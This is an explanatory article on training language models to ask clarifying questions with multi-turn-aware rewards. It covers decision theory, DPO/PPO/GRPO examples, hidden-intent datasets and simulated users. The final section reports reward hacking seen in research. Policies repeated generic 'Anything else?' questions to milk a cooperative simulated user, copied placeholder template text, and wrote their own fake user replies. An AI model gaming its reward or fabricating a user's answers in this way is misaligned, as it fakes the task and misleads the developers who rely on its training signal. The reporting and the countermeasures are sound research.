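# Multi-turn-aware rewards: training language models to ask before acting

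## Why rating one reply at a time undervalues a question

A language model asks a clarifying question to learn what a user wants before it answers or acts. Developers train chatbots and agents largely by scoring their replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. Clarifying questions tend to score badly because they deliver nothing by themselves. Their benefit comes a message or more later, when the user's answer lets the model do the right thing. A next-turn reward misses that benefit because it covers only the reply itself. A multi-turn-aware reward scores a reply according to how the conversation goes afterwards.

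Suppose a user tells an assistant with access to their files to "delete the old reports", and two folders fit that description. One holds superseded drafts, and the other holds last year's quarterly reports. Given the context, there is a 60% chance that the user means the drafts, so an assistant that deletes them without asking is right 60% of the time. Suppose asking first raises that to 95%, and in the other 5% of cases the user misreads the question or the model misreads the answer.

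A rater who sees only the two candidate replies reads one that reports the drafts are gone and one that asks which folder the user meant. If a finished and correct job scores 1 and anything else scores 0, this rater gives the deletion an expected score of 0.60 and the question 0, since both folders are still there. A second rater uses the same scale but reads each conversation to its end and knows which folder the user meant. This rater's scores average 0.60 for the deletion and 0.95 for the question, which reverses the ranking. Asking therefore adds 0.35, so it is the better choice as long as the interruption takes away less than that for the user.

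A rater could imagine the rest of the conversation and give the question some credit, but it is hard to judge how much. The question's value depends on whether the user will answer and on what this particular model will do with the answer. If the model would still delete the wrong folder after getting an answer, asking doesn't help, and the rater can't tell that from the question alone.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that current models guess so readily because of how preference data is collected. Annotators typically read a conversation and rank options for the assistant's next message, which can tilt them towards answers that are complete but presumptuous. Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, suspect the same and add that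 annotators often cannot infer what the real user wanted. Both papers offer this explanation as a conjecture, and the guessing itself is easier to measure than its cause.

### What untrained models do with a vague request

Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model classify them. More than 23% lacked at least one fact that a good answer would depend on. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, asked clarifying questions somewhat more often as queries got vaguer, but it was still much more likely to answer directly at every level of vagueness.

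They then ran a two-step test with film recommendations. Each simulated user, played by a prompted language model, had hidden preferences and revealed one only when the chatbot explicitly asked about it. The score was the share of four possible constraints that the recommended films satisfied. At the first step, direct answers scored higher than hedging, in which the chatbot lists many answers for many cases, because the irrelevant films lowered the average. Asking a clarifying question scored zero because the chatbot had not recommended anything yet, so rating only the first reply would have ranked asking last. Conversations that opened with a question scored much higher at the second step, especially when the original query was very vague.

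The questions also didn't give the user much to read. On average, they were the shortest type of reply at every level of vagueness, while direct answers to the vaguest queries were the longest, padded with explanations and long lists. However, the simulated user was unusually patient and answered whatever it could.

The reward for a question has to depend on what the user's answer makes possible, because a model can ask often without asking anything useful. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, on shopping dialogues in which a phrase like "that jacket" may fit several items. Without any instruction to ask, the model asked questions in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 79.2% of a policy that never asks. Most of its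 questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, and only a handful asked which item the user meant. A flat bonus for question marks would have rewarded them all equally.

### Dialogue as a decision with a hidden state

The folder problem has a standard mathematical form, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). An agent acts step by step in a world whose state it cannot see. After each action it receives a reward and an observation that depends on the hidden state. In a dialogue, the hidden state is the user's intent, the actions are the assistant's messages and operations, and the observations are what the user says. The agent works from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation.

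In the example the belief starts at 0.60 for the drafts and 0.40 for the quarterly reports. Say the user's reply points to the right folder 95% of the time. If the reply is "the quarterly reports", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{quarterly} \mid \text{reply}) = \frac{0.40 \times 0.95}{0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.05} \approx 0.93.$$

If the reply is "the drafts", the assistant's belief in the drafts rises to about 0.97. After either reply, the assistant should do what the user said, and averaged over both replies it succeeds 95% of the time. Asking the question brought no immediate reward, but the reply improved the assistant's belief, which changed its action.

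Researchers used this kind of reasoning long before language models could hold a conversation. From the late 1990s they treated the dialogue manager, the part of a telephone system that decides what to say next, as something a machine could learn. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) formalized dialogue design as an optimization problem over a sequence of decisions. Learning by trial and error takes a great many conversations, but Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (2006) that the available recordings covered only a small fraction of possible dialogues and might not contain the best strategy. Developers therefore usually fitted a statistical model of the user to recorded dialogues, then trained the dialogue manager against that model for as long as they liked.

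Paek and Horvitz, in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2000), described conversation as a repeated choice between acting and repairing a possible misunderstanding. Their Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desks at Microsoft, assigned probabilities to what a visitor might want and chose the action with the highest expected utility. When a visitor asked for Fred Smith and the speech recognizer garbled half the sentence, the system still gave a visit a high enough probability to place the call without checking. It chose questions by computing the value of information, which is how much better its best decision would be, on average, once it knew the answer. In the folder example, that value is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

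Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, describes a toy ticket-booking system that earns +10 for printing the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each question. On that scale, guessing between the two folders is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points, while asking first is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 − 1 = 8. In simulation, a system that tracked the probability of each goal the traveller might have beat one that tracked only its best guess, and the lead grew as speech recognition got worse.

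These systems had narrow domains and stilted language, but a question could earn its keep in them, because training maximized the total reward of the dialogue. Chatbots built on large language models came with fluent language and a different objective. Developers tuned them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies and training favours the kind they prefer. Herlihy and colleagues set the two objectives side by side. Write $g$ for the user's goal, $q$ for the opening request, $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the assistant's messages, $o_1, o_2, \dots$ for the user's responses and $U$ for how well things turned out for the user. A good conversational policy maximizes the average of

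$$U(g, q, a_1, o_1, a_2, \dots, a_T),$$

whereas standard RLHF maximizes the average of

$$U(g, q, a_1).$$

Everything the user says in reply has dropped out of the second expression, and with it the reason to ask.

Adding up next-turn scores for every message does not recover the value of a question, because high scores on every turn need not produce a high score for the conversation. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an engaging article. A model can draft an introduction and then a conclusion that are each good when read alone but do not fit together. *COLLABLLM* therefore scores the whole conversation and credits each reply according to its simulated consequences.

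The older formulation is still in use. In *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), an agent keeps a belief over a set of candidate targets, estimates at every turn how uncertain that belief is, and uses the estimate to choose between gathering more information and committing to a target. The main change since the telephone systems is the source of the uncertainty. Williams was concerned with misheard words, whereas a text chatbot receives every word correctly but can still lack a fact it needs.

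### The training methods

A policy is a rule for choosing the next message or action based on the conversation so far. For a language model, the policy is a probability $\pi(y \mid h)$ for every possible reply $y$ given the history $h$, and training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's weights. A rollout is one sampled continuation of the conversation, in which the policy and the simulated user take turns until the task ends or they reach a limit. The reward is the rollout's numerical score.

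The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example conversations where the assistant behaves well and trains the model to predict the assistant's words. This can teach a model to ask questions and how to phrase them, but not how much a decision helps or harms the user. As Khebour and Krishnaswamy point out, imitation counts an unneeded question and a wrong answer alike, as one mismatch with the example, even if the wrong answer is twenty times worse for the user. Many projects use SFT as a first stage and then continue with one of the methods below.

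Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from preference pairs: two replies to the same history, one marked as preferred ($y^+$) and one as rejected ($y^-$). It compares the policy with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood after SFT, and minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid h)}\right).$$

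Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to departures from the reference. At the start the two models agree, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.63. The formula is the same however the preferred reply was chosen. With labels from the rater who saw one message, it trains the assistant to guess more often. The rater who saw the outcome would swap the two labels, and the same formula would then train the assistant to ask. Much of the work on clarifying questions therefore goes into the labels. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, judge a question after one further exchange.

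Other methods learn from rollouts scored with a number. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) rests on the advantage, $A$, which measures how much better an action turned out than expected; in the usual setup a second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, in small steps. If $\rho$ is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, PPO maximizes

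$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where clip holds the ratio within a narrow band around 1, so that the policy gains nothing by moving further on the strength of one batch of samples.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. It samples several rollouts from the same starting point and compares each with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

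On Khebour and Krishnaswamy's scale, the assistant earns +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. If it handles the folder request four times, it might ask and then delete the right folder twice (0.9 each), guess right once (1) and guess wrong once (−1). The group mean is then 0.45, and the advantages are about +0.54 for each rollout with a question, +0.66 for the lucky guess and −1.73 for the unlucky one. The lucky guess is therefore reinforced most in this group. Asking comes out ahead only over many groups, since it earns 0.8 on average and guessing earns 0.2, so a developer who trains on too few samples may never see the difference.

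Luck is one part of credit assignment, the wider problem of working out which message in a dialogue deserves credit or blame for the outcome. When GRPO treats a whole conversation as one unit, every word the assistant produced in it gets the same advantage. If the assistant asked which folder the user meant, then asked whether the user was having a good day, and then deleted the right files, training reinforces both questions equally. Next-turn scoring avoids this but gives the useful question no reward. Most methods for teaching models to ask are meant to avoid both problems, by simulating what follows a single reply, training a critic to value each turn, or measuring how much the model learned from the user's answer.

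### The order of the work

To train an assistant on the folder request and thousands like it, a developer starts with tasks that each have a hidden intent and a way to check the result. The hidden intent is a full goal or missing detail that is stored in the training environment but not shown to the model. The developer then adds a simulated user who reveals that intent only when asked, chooses a reward, and runs the optimization with DPO, PPO, GRPO or a similar method. The reward determines how many turns ahead are scored and what counts as a good ending. The developer also has to set a penalty for each question the model asks. With no penalty, nothing discourages the model from continuing to ask, and with too high a penalty, it goes back to guessing. The trained model then has to work with real people, who may be vaguer than the simulated user, may not know the answer themselves, or may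 close the window when an assistant replies to a simple request with a question.

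## Building tasks in which the user's intent is hidden

Each training task needs a hidden intent, a request that states only part of it, and a way to check the result against the full intent. For the folder request, the environment would record that the user means the quarterly reports, the model would read "delete the old reports", and the environment would then check which folder was deleted. Chat logs rarely supply all of this, because people don't type everything they mean. Developers therefore usually start with something complete, such as an answered question, a detailed description or a task with tests, and write a vaguer request from it.

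### Questions with several correct answers

Some questions are already ambiguous. "When did *Dune* come out?" has at least three good answers: 1965 for the novel, and 1984 and 2021 for two film versions. If annotators have recorded all three, the environment can treat each date as a different user who typed the same words. Zhang and colleagues build their tasks this way. The simulated user knows one of the dates and replies accordingly, and the model succeeds if its final answer matches. Replying "2021" straight away satisfies one user in three, while asking "the novel or a film?" lets the model satisfy the novel's reader and, by guessing, one of the two film viewers.

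The questions come from NQ-Open and AmbigQA. NQ-Open is a collection of real Google searches, each answered from Wikipedia by up to five annotators. AmbigQA's annotators reviewed part of NQ-Open for other ways to interpret the questions. They judged about 56% of the questions ambiguous and found 2.6 times as many answers to them as NQ-Open's annotators had. The test set has 788 questions with one answer each and 1,172 with an average of 3.7 answers.

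These datasets are easy to reuse, but a second recorded answer does not always mean a second intent. Some NQ-Open answers differ only in format, such as "5 May" and "May 5", so a clarifying question would be pointless. The target answer also serves as the hidden intent, so the simulated user can reveal it. When Zhang and colleagues evaluate a model, they discard any simulated user reply that contains the target answer and count the attempt as a failure. In the *Dune* case, a model that asked a sensible question would fail if the user replied "the 1984 film".

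### Redacting a full description

Matching strings works for dates and names, but a request for a picture or an essay has many acceptable results. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, check individual details instead. They started from DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long descriptions written by people, and turned each description into a task:

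1. A language model splits the description into atomic details, each stating one checkable fact. It gives every detail an importance weight between 0 and 1 and a yes/no check, such as "Is the car red?"
2. The program draws a number *k* between 1 and 15 and hides *k* of the details, choosing heavier ones more often.
3. The language model rewrites the remaining details as a request of one to three sentences, with instructions not to state or hint at anything hidden.
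4. The assistant talks to a simulated user who has the whole description. It then writes out the image it thinks the user wants, and a judge model runs each hidden detail's check on that text.

The score is the recovered utility, the share of the hidden weight that ends up in the assistant's text:

$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\, \chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

Here $y$ is the assistant's final text, $H$ is the set of hidden details, $w_i$ is the weight of detail $i$, and $\chi_i(y)$ is 1 if the text passes the check for detail $i$ and 0 if it doesn't.

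Suppose a user wants a concert poster with six details, and the program hides three of them from the assistant: the trumpet, the background and the lettering. After a few questions, the assistant has found out about the first two but not the lettering.

| Detail | Weight | In the request | In the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The poster is for a jazz concert | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| The concert is on 14 March | 0.9 | yes | yes |
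| The layout is portrait | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| A trumpet is the main image | 0.8 | no | yes |
| The background is dark blue | 0.5 | no | yes |
| The title is in white capitals | 0.3 | no | no |

The recovered utility is (0.8 + 0.5) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) ≈ 0.81. Counting all six details, the poster scores 3.7 out of 4.0, or 0.925. The request already contained 60% of the total weight, so the full score equals 0.6 + 0.4 × $u_{\text{rec}}$, and the two scores rise together. This holds only if the assistant keeps every detail the user stated. If it changed the date to 15 March, the full score would fall, but the recovered utility would still be 0.81.

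In training, Pranav M R and colleagues gave every detail the same weight, so this poster would score 2/3. Weighting the details differently made little difference in their tests. Within each evaluation, the weighted and unweighted scores correlated at 0.985 or above, and the evaluations ranked in the same order under both.

The procedure requires very detailed descriptions, but no recorded conversations. Only 479 of 2,000 descriptions could be split into the required minimum of 20 details. That minimum leaves at least five details in the request even when the program hides 15. The resulting tasks were divided into 290 for training, 111 for validation and 78 for testing.

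Hidden details can also depend on one another. One test request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a dark pole. Its eight hidden details include the black horse and buggy on the sign and the direction they face. An assistant is unlikely to ask which way the horse faces until it learns there is a horse, so the order of its questions matters.

### Conversations with ambiguity labels

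Human annotators can also hide the user's intent. For *PACIFIC*, Deng, Lei and colleagues (2022) hired postgraduates in finance and related fields to rewrite questions about company reports as conversations. When a question named several things, the annotator could leave one out. A question about write-offs of lease and loan receivables in December 2019 became "What were the write-offs in December 2019?" A second annotator wrote the clarifying question, and the omitted phrase became the user's reply. Clarifying questions make up 2,462 of the 19,008 turns, or 13%.

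*Abg-CoQA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) created ambiguity by shortening conversations about a text passage to the last turn or two. It selected questions that a model answered correctly with the whole conversation but incorrectly with the shortened one. Annotators then decided which questions were ambiguous and wrote a clarifying question for each, along with the possible replies and an answer for each reply. In one conversation about the film *Out of Africa*, "What did she do?" could refer to Meryl Streep or to the character she plays. Even after this selection, annotators judged only 994 of 8,615 questions (11.5%) to be ambiguous.

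*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses both datasets for training, along with AmbigNQ, the question set behind AmbigQA. It lists the ambiguous shares as 16% for PACIFIC, 22% for Abg-CoQA and 79% for AmbigNQ, all higher than the 13%, 11.5% and 56% above. The differences probably come from different splits and ways of counting, since PACIFIC's development split is 16% ambiguous. Anyone reusing the data should recount the ambiguous examples in the portion they train on.

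Labels let a developer reward the decision to ask separately from the answer, as Li and colleagues do. But the labels can be unreliable. When two annotators judged the same 68 Abg-CoQA questions, their agreement on which were ambiguous was only 0.26 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. PACIFIC's labels are more reliable because its annotators knew what information they had removed.

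### Removing details from agent tasks

An agent that edits files or repairs code leaves a result that a program can test. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes tasks from three existing benchmarks, covering office work, code repair and the use of software tools, and removes details from the instructions. It includes only tasks on which leading models already did reasonably well with full instructions, so that the missing detail would be the likely cause of a later failure.

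A language model first marks the removable pieces of each instruction, which may concern the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. It rates each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the wrong value would ruin the task) and for guessability (whether the agent could work out the right one). The priority of a piece is

$$\text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability}).$$

The required name of an output file gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because someone has to tell the agent. The name of an equally critical input file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find the file by listing the folder.

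The language model then deletes the piece or makes it vague. One task asks the agent to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue and gives the exact color code. With that detail deleted, the task only asks the agent to change the background color. The vague versions ask for "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". Vague wording was the hardest for Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 19.2% of such tasks within three attempts, compared with 29.6% when the detail was deleted. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, while a missing detail is easier to notice.

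Finally, Pu and colleagues run agents several times on each version and sort the versions by what happens. They made 233 versions of 13 office tasks by deletion:

- In 146, the agent failed every time (*outcome-critical*).
- In 54, the results varied from one attempt to the next (*divergent*).
- In 15, the agent succeeded every time without the detail (*benign*).
- In 18, the deletion had created a *new task*. Every attempt reached the same result, and a judge model agreed that it satisfied the request as written.

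A task made by deleting a detail from a request is unfair to the model if the remaining request still seems complete. For example, if a developer deletes the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34, the result is a clear request to find all users. An agent has no reason to ask about ages, and a reward that penalizes it for not asking would teach it to doubt clear requests.

The published collection has 285 outcome-critical, divergent and benign versions from the three benchmarks. Pu and colleagues built it to test agents, but the same steps would work for making training tasks.

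### How much to hide, and how often

If every training request is missing something, a model can learn to ask questions regardless of the request. All of the image tasks hide at least one detail, so they can teach an assistant what to ask but not when not to ask. Datasets like PACIFIC also include clear requests, and the developer has to choose what proportion of requests are clear.

The proportion matters most before the model has learned to tell clear requests from vague ones. Suppose a question adds 0.35 to the score on a vague request, as it did with the folders, adds nothing on a clear one, and always costs 0.1. A model that can't tell the difference gains from asking every time only if

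$$p \times 0.35 > 0.1,$$

where $p$ is the share of vague requests, so the break-even point is about 29%. With PACIFIC's 13% it would do better never to ask, and with 79%, as in AmbigNQ, it would do better always to ask. Never asking is the harder habit to break, because a model that has stopped asking produces no rollouts with questions for training to reward.

Vague requests probably make up a fairly low share of real traffic. Herlihy and colleagues found that more than 23% of the chatbot queries they sampled lacked an important fact. A developer may well want a higher share in training, but should then test the model on a realistic mix.

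The number of hidden details needs to vary too. If it were always three, a model could learn to ask three questions and stop, whatever the user said. Pranav M R and colleagues draw the number, *k*, uniformly from 1 to 15 for each task and don't tell the assistant what it is. However, their training ends every conversation after at most *k* questions, so the assistant never practises deciding when it has asked enough. When the trained assistants were allowed to decide when to stop, they tended to stop too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less of the hidden detail than when they had to ask *k* questions.

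Hiding more information also makes a task predictably harder. On LHAW's tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of tasks missing one piece of information and 38.7% of those missing two. Giving it a way to ask the user added 13 points when one piece was missing and 42 when two were.

### Ambiguous to whom?

A question that is clear to a person can still lead a model to give several different answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is better to train on ambiguities that people notice or on questions that a model answers in different ways. For the human version, they used the answers that AmbigQA's annotators had collected. For the model version, they had Llama 2 7B answer each NQ-Open question 20 times, using ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and kept the distinct answers. They dropped questions where none of these matched an annotator's answer, since the model may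 have lacked the knowledge to answer them. GPT-4 then wrote a clarifying question to distinguish between the answers in each set of answers.

The researchers fine-tuned three models, one on 4,000 examples of one kind, one on 4,000 of the other, and one on all 8,000, and then gave each the same preference training. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the models' final answers match the annotators'.

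| Model trained | Human ambiguity | Llama 2's ambiguity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.9 | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 32.3 | 32.9 | 33.9 |

The set built from Llama 2's answers gave better results than the set built from human answers for all three models, even though the test used human answers. The advantage was largest for Llama 2, which suggests that each model would benefit from a set built from its own answers. The difference was small for the other two models. The combined set's lead could partly reflect its size, since it had twice as many examples.

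The choice of label also affects how good a result looks. Li and colleagues trained a model on PACIFIC and found that it asked a clarifying question for 9.4% of a sample of NQ-Open questions, which they present as a sign of restraint. But AmbigQA's annotators considered more than half of NQ-Open ambiguous, and by their standard the model asks far too rarely.

### Checking that the model has to ask

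The most useful check is a no-asking floor, which is the model's score when it does the task without asking any questions. In the poster example, an assistant might pick dark blue because it suits a jazz concert, and would then recover one of the three hidden details without asking. The caution sign has the same weakness, because its hidden details include a blue sky and the request already mentions daytime.

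Pranav M R and colleagues found that their untrained assistant recovered 14.8% of the hidden details without asking and 27.7% when it asked *k* questions. After training against a simulated user who answered everything, it recovered 13.6% without asking and 78.2% with questions. Asking added about 13 percentage points before training and 65 after. It was essential to measure the score without questions again after training, because the assistant could have improved by guessing better.

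A few guessable details do little harm under GRPO. If the model guesses the blue sky in every rollout of a group, all the scores rise equally, and subtracting the group's average cancels the gain. But when most of the details are guessable, asking a question can add little to the score.

A high floor can also mean that the request reveals the hidden detail. In one of LHAW's examples, the original task is to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened version leaves out the calculation but still asks for a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The model is expected to ask what to calculate, but the column heading already makes that clear. A developer can catch such leaks in redacted tasks by running the checks for the hidden details on the request alone, before any conversation. If a check passes, the request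 leaks that detail. It is also worth running the checks for the details that were meant to stay, because the rewriting can accidentally remove some of them.

Deleting details can also make an instruction nonsensical. In the spreadsheet task, the original instruction was to center all cell values horizontally. The shortened version is to make sure that all cell values "are in their cells", which they always are, so the agent has no hint that it should ask about alignment.

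A developer can check whether missing details matter by comparing the score on the full instructions with the score when details are missing and the agent can't ask questions. On LHAW's tool-use tasks, the average success rate of five models fell from 96% with full instructions to 44% with details missing, then rose to 73% when the agents could ask. For code repair, the average fell only from 91% to 73%, and asking raised it to 79%. The agents could do without many of those missing details or find them in the code.

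These results depend on the model. Of the code-repair tasks that Pu and colleagues labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Both models date from 2025, and their successors can probably infer more. A developer should therefore repeat the trials with the model they intend to train, and drop or relabel the tasks it can already solve without asking.

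Users may be unable to supply a detail even when it matters. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which covers software tasks, bases its training rewards both on how much a missing detail affects success and on whether the user can answer the question. A simulated user with the full specification can always give the color code for sky blue, but a manager who just wants blue headers may not have a particular code in mind.

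## Building the simulated user, and how models exploit it

During training, the simulated user's reply largely decides what a question earns. Suppose the model asks "Which reports do you mean?" before it deletes a folder. If the simulated user replies "last year's quarterly reports", the model deletes the right folder and the question gets the credit. If the reply is "the old ones", the same question earns nothing. With $a$ for the question, $g$ for the hidden intent and $o$ for the reply, the expected reward for asking is

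$$\sum_o P_{\text{sim}}(o \mid a, g)\, S(o, g),$$

where $P_{\text{sim}}$ is the probability that the simulated user gives that reply and $S$ is the score the model reaches after it. A developer who rewrites the simulated user's instructions changes $P_{\text{sim}}$. That can reverse the ranking of two questions even though the task and the scoring stay the same.

### Choosing who plays the user

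The simplest simulated user is a script that stores each hidden detail under a label, such as "background color", and returns it when a question matches the label. It can't reveal anything else, but it has to recognize the question. If it looks for the word "background", it won't recognize "What should be behind the trumpet?", and the policy will learn the script's vocabulary instead of what to ask. A language model playing the user can handle varied wording, but it doesn't always follow its instructions.

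A developer can prompt an existing language model to play the user or train one to do it. Pranav M R and colleagues prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive model, to play the user in roughly 150,000 training conversations. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate replies that GPT-4 had written, which cost less than calling GPT-4 throughout. For the final tests they switched to GPT-4, so that a policy couldn't score well just by learning the quirks of the simulated user it trained with. The two simulators weren't fully independent, though, because the training simulator had learned from GPT-4's replies.

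The simulated user also needs a rule for what happens after the model answers or acts. In most of this research the conversation ends there, so a wrong guess is final. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also tested a user who could correct a wrong answer. Its assistant needs no training and estimates the value of a question before asking it. With corrections allowed, the assistant asked fewer questions, because a correction often supplied the same information. A policy trained with a user who never corrects anything could learn to ask too much on tasks where mistakes are easy to fix.

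### What the simulated user knows and gives away

The simulated user's instructions have to cover vague questions and questions it can't answer from the information it has. Four projects handle these cases differently. One of the four, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from PACIFIC's), trains a model to ask a shop's simulated customers questions.

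| Project | What the simulated user is given | Reply to a vague question | Reply when it has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, in testing | The expected answer | No special rule | None, and the attempt counts as a failure |
| Li and colleagues | The question the user meant | Asks the model to be specific | Says the question is irrelevant |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | The full image description | Asks for a question about one specific thing | States no preference |
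| Deng and colleagues, in training | The customer's full goal | Says there is nothing to add | Says it doesn't remember |

Li and colleagues give the simulated user the least information. One of their questions asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. They tell the simulated user that the user meant 31 December 2019, but they don't give it the figure, 73,260, so it can't reveal the answer. They also instruct it to leave out numbers such as dollar amounts, keep each reply to at most 20 words, and answer only the one thing the model asked about.

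Each rule for the simulated user affects what the policy learns. Pranav M R and colleagues instruct their simulated user to answer only the most relevant part of a question that covers several things. This stops a model from requesting the entire description in one sentence. However, a person asked "What size and color?" would normally give both, so the rule can teach a model to use two turns when one would be enough.

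Letting the simulated user state no preference is useful because otherwise it often invents a detail, which the judge can't check against the description. When the number of questions is limited, an assistant that asks a poor question also loses a chance to learn something useful. In tests of the two trained assistants, 15% and 17% of the simulated user's replies stated no preference, so about one question in six brought no new detail.

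### When the user loses patience

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one assistant with a patient user, who answers every question, and another with an impatient user, who may stop at any point. The impatient user's patience, $p$, is the number of questions it answers before it asks for the result. They draw it from the distribution

$$\Pr(p \le b) = \left(\frac{b}{B}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad b = 1, \dots, B,$$

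where $B$ is the largest number of questions the assistant may ask and $\alpha$ controls when users tend to leave. With $\alpha = 1$, every stopping point is equally likely. They chose $\alpha = 1.5$ by judgement, which makes later stopping points more likely than earlier ones.

The caution-sign request has eight hidden details and a limit of one question per detail, so $B = 8$. The chance that the simulated user answers at most four questions is $(4/8)^{1.5} \approx 0.35$, and the chance that it answers at most three is $(3/8)^{1.5} \approx 0.23$, so it stops after exactly four with probability 0.12. It stops after the first question 4% of the time and answers all eight 18% of the time. On average it answers 5.3 questions, about two-thirds of the limit.

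The training program draws one value of $p$ for each group of 32 rollouts. If each rollout had its own value, one with mediocre questions could score higher than one with good questions because its user happened to stay longer, and training would reinforce the mediocre questions.

Training with the impatient user brought no clear advantage. When the test users were impatient too, the assistant trained this way recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, compared with 69.1% for the assistant trained with a patient user. This may be partly because the reward counted every hidden detail equally, except where one answer led to others, while a user who might leave early should push a model to ask about the most important details first. For example, learning that two birds sit apart on a light pole was worth as much as learning that the sign shows a horse and buggy.

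The formula also does not account for what the assistant asks. When Pranav M R and colleagues tested with people, participants answered fewer questions from the better assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. The researchers suggest that future simulated users could do the same, because the program tracks which details are still missing.

### The question that works on every request

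Deng and colleagues train their model in τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer requests with software tools. Their model, Qwen3-1.7B, monitors the agent and decides after each tool call whether to ask the customer a question. Its reward is how much the customer's reply raises the probability the model assigns to the customer's true goal.

The standard instructions tell the simulated customer to reveal information gradually and keep the conversation natural. This suits a test, since a customer who stated everything at once would leave the model nothing to ask. But during training, when the model asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the cooperative customer responded by revealing the next part of its goal. The policy quickly collapsed into repeating such questions, which earned high rewards in training but failed in more complex cases that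 required precise constraints, and made the conversations loop unnaturally.

Training would favor asking "Anything else?" because the question can earn reward repeatedly without the model understanding the request. For example, one τ-Bench customer wants to exchange a light bulb for a brighter one with Wi-Fi, exchange an office chair, and settle up through PayPal. A question about Wi-Fi earns reward only once, and only if the model has worked out that this detail is missing, whereas "Anything else?" earns reward until the customer has nothing left to reveal.

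Suppose a specific question finds a missing detail 60% of the time and earns 0.5 when it does, for an average reward of 0.3, while the generic question always earns 0.4. The generic question earns more on average, so the variant of GRPO that Deng and colleagues use makes it more common. Eventually the model samples few specific questions, so it gets little chance to improve them.

Deng and colleagues saw this in preliminary experiments but don't report how fast it happened or how much reward it earned. They responded by making the simulated user strict, so that it gives information only when a question is specific and relevant. If the model asks something vague, the user replies "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks it to be more specific. With the numbers above, the generic question earns nothing, while the specific one still earns 0.30.

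Under another rule, the strict user replies "Who are you talking to?" when the model outputs placeholder text, such as "Your concise and specific clarifying question to the user here". The rule was probably added because the small model did this, since a model can easily copy a template instead of filling it in.

Open questions are sometimes the right ones, but training only with the strict user doesn't reward them. A person asked "Is there anything else I should know?" may remember that the parcel has to arrive by Friday, which the model would not have asked about.

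Deng and colleagues train with the strict user but test with the standard one. This keeps their results comparable with other work on τ-Bench and shows whether the learned questions still work on a customer with different instructions. But the standard user still rewards generic questions, so a good test score alone can't show that the policy has stopped asking them. The trained model asked 1.3 times per task, down from 4.2 before training, so it doesn't seem to be asking in a loop. Testing the finished policy with both users and comparing the scores would be a more direct check.

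Li and colleagues found that a model can also bypass the simulated user. In some failed attempts, their model wrote a question and then a plausible reply to it, without waiting for the user. In others, it restated the request without asking anything. Li and colleagues subtract 0.3 from the reward when a question is malformed. A developer can also cut off the model's message at the end of the question, so that any reply must come from the simulated user.

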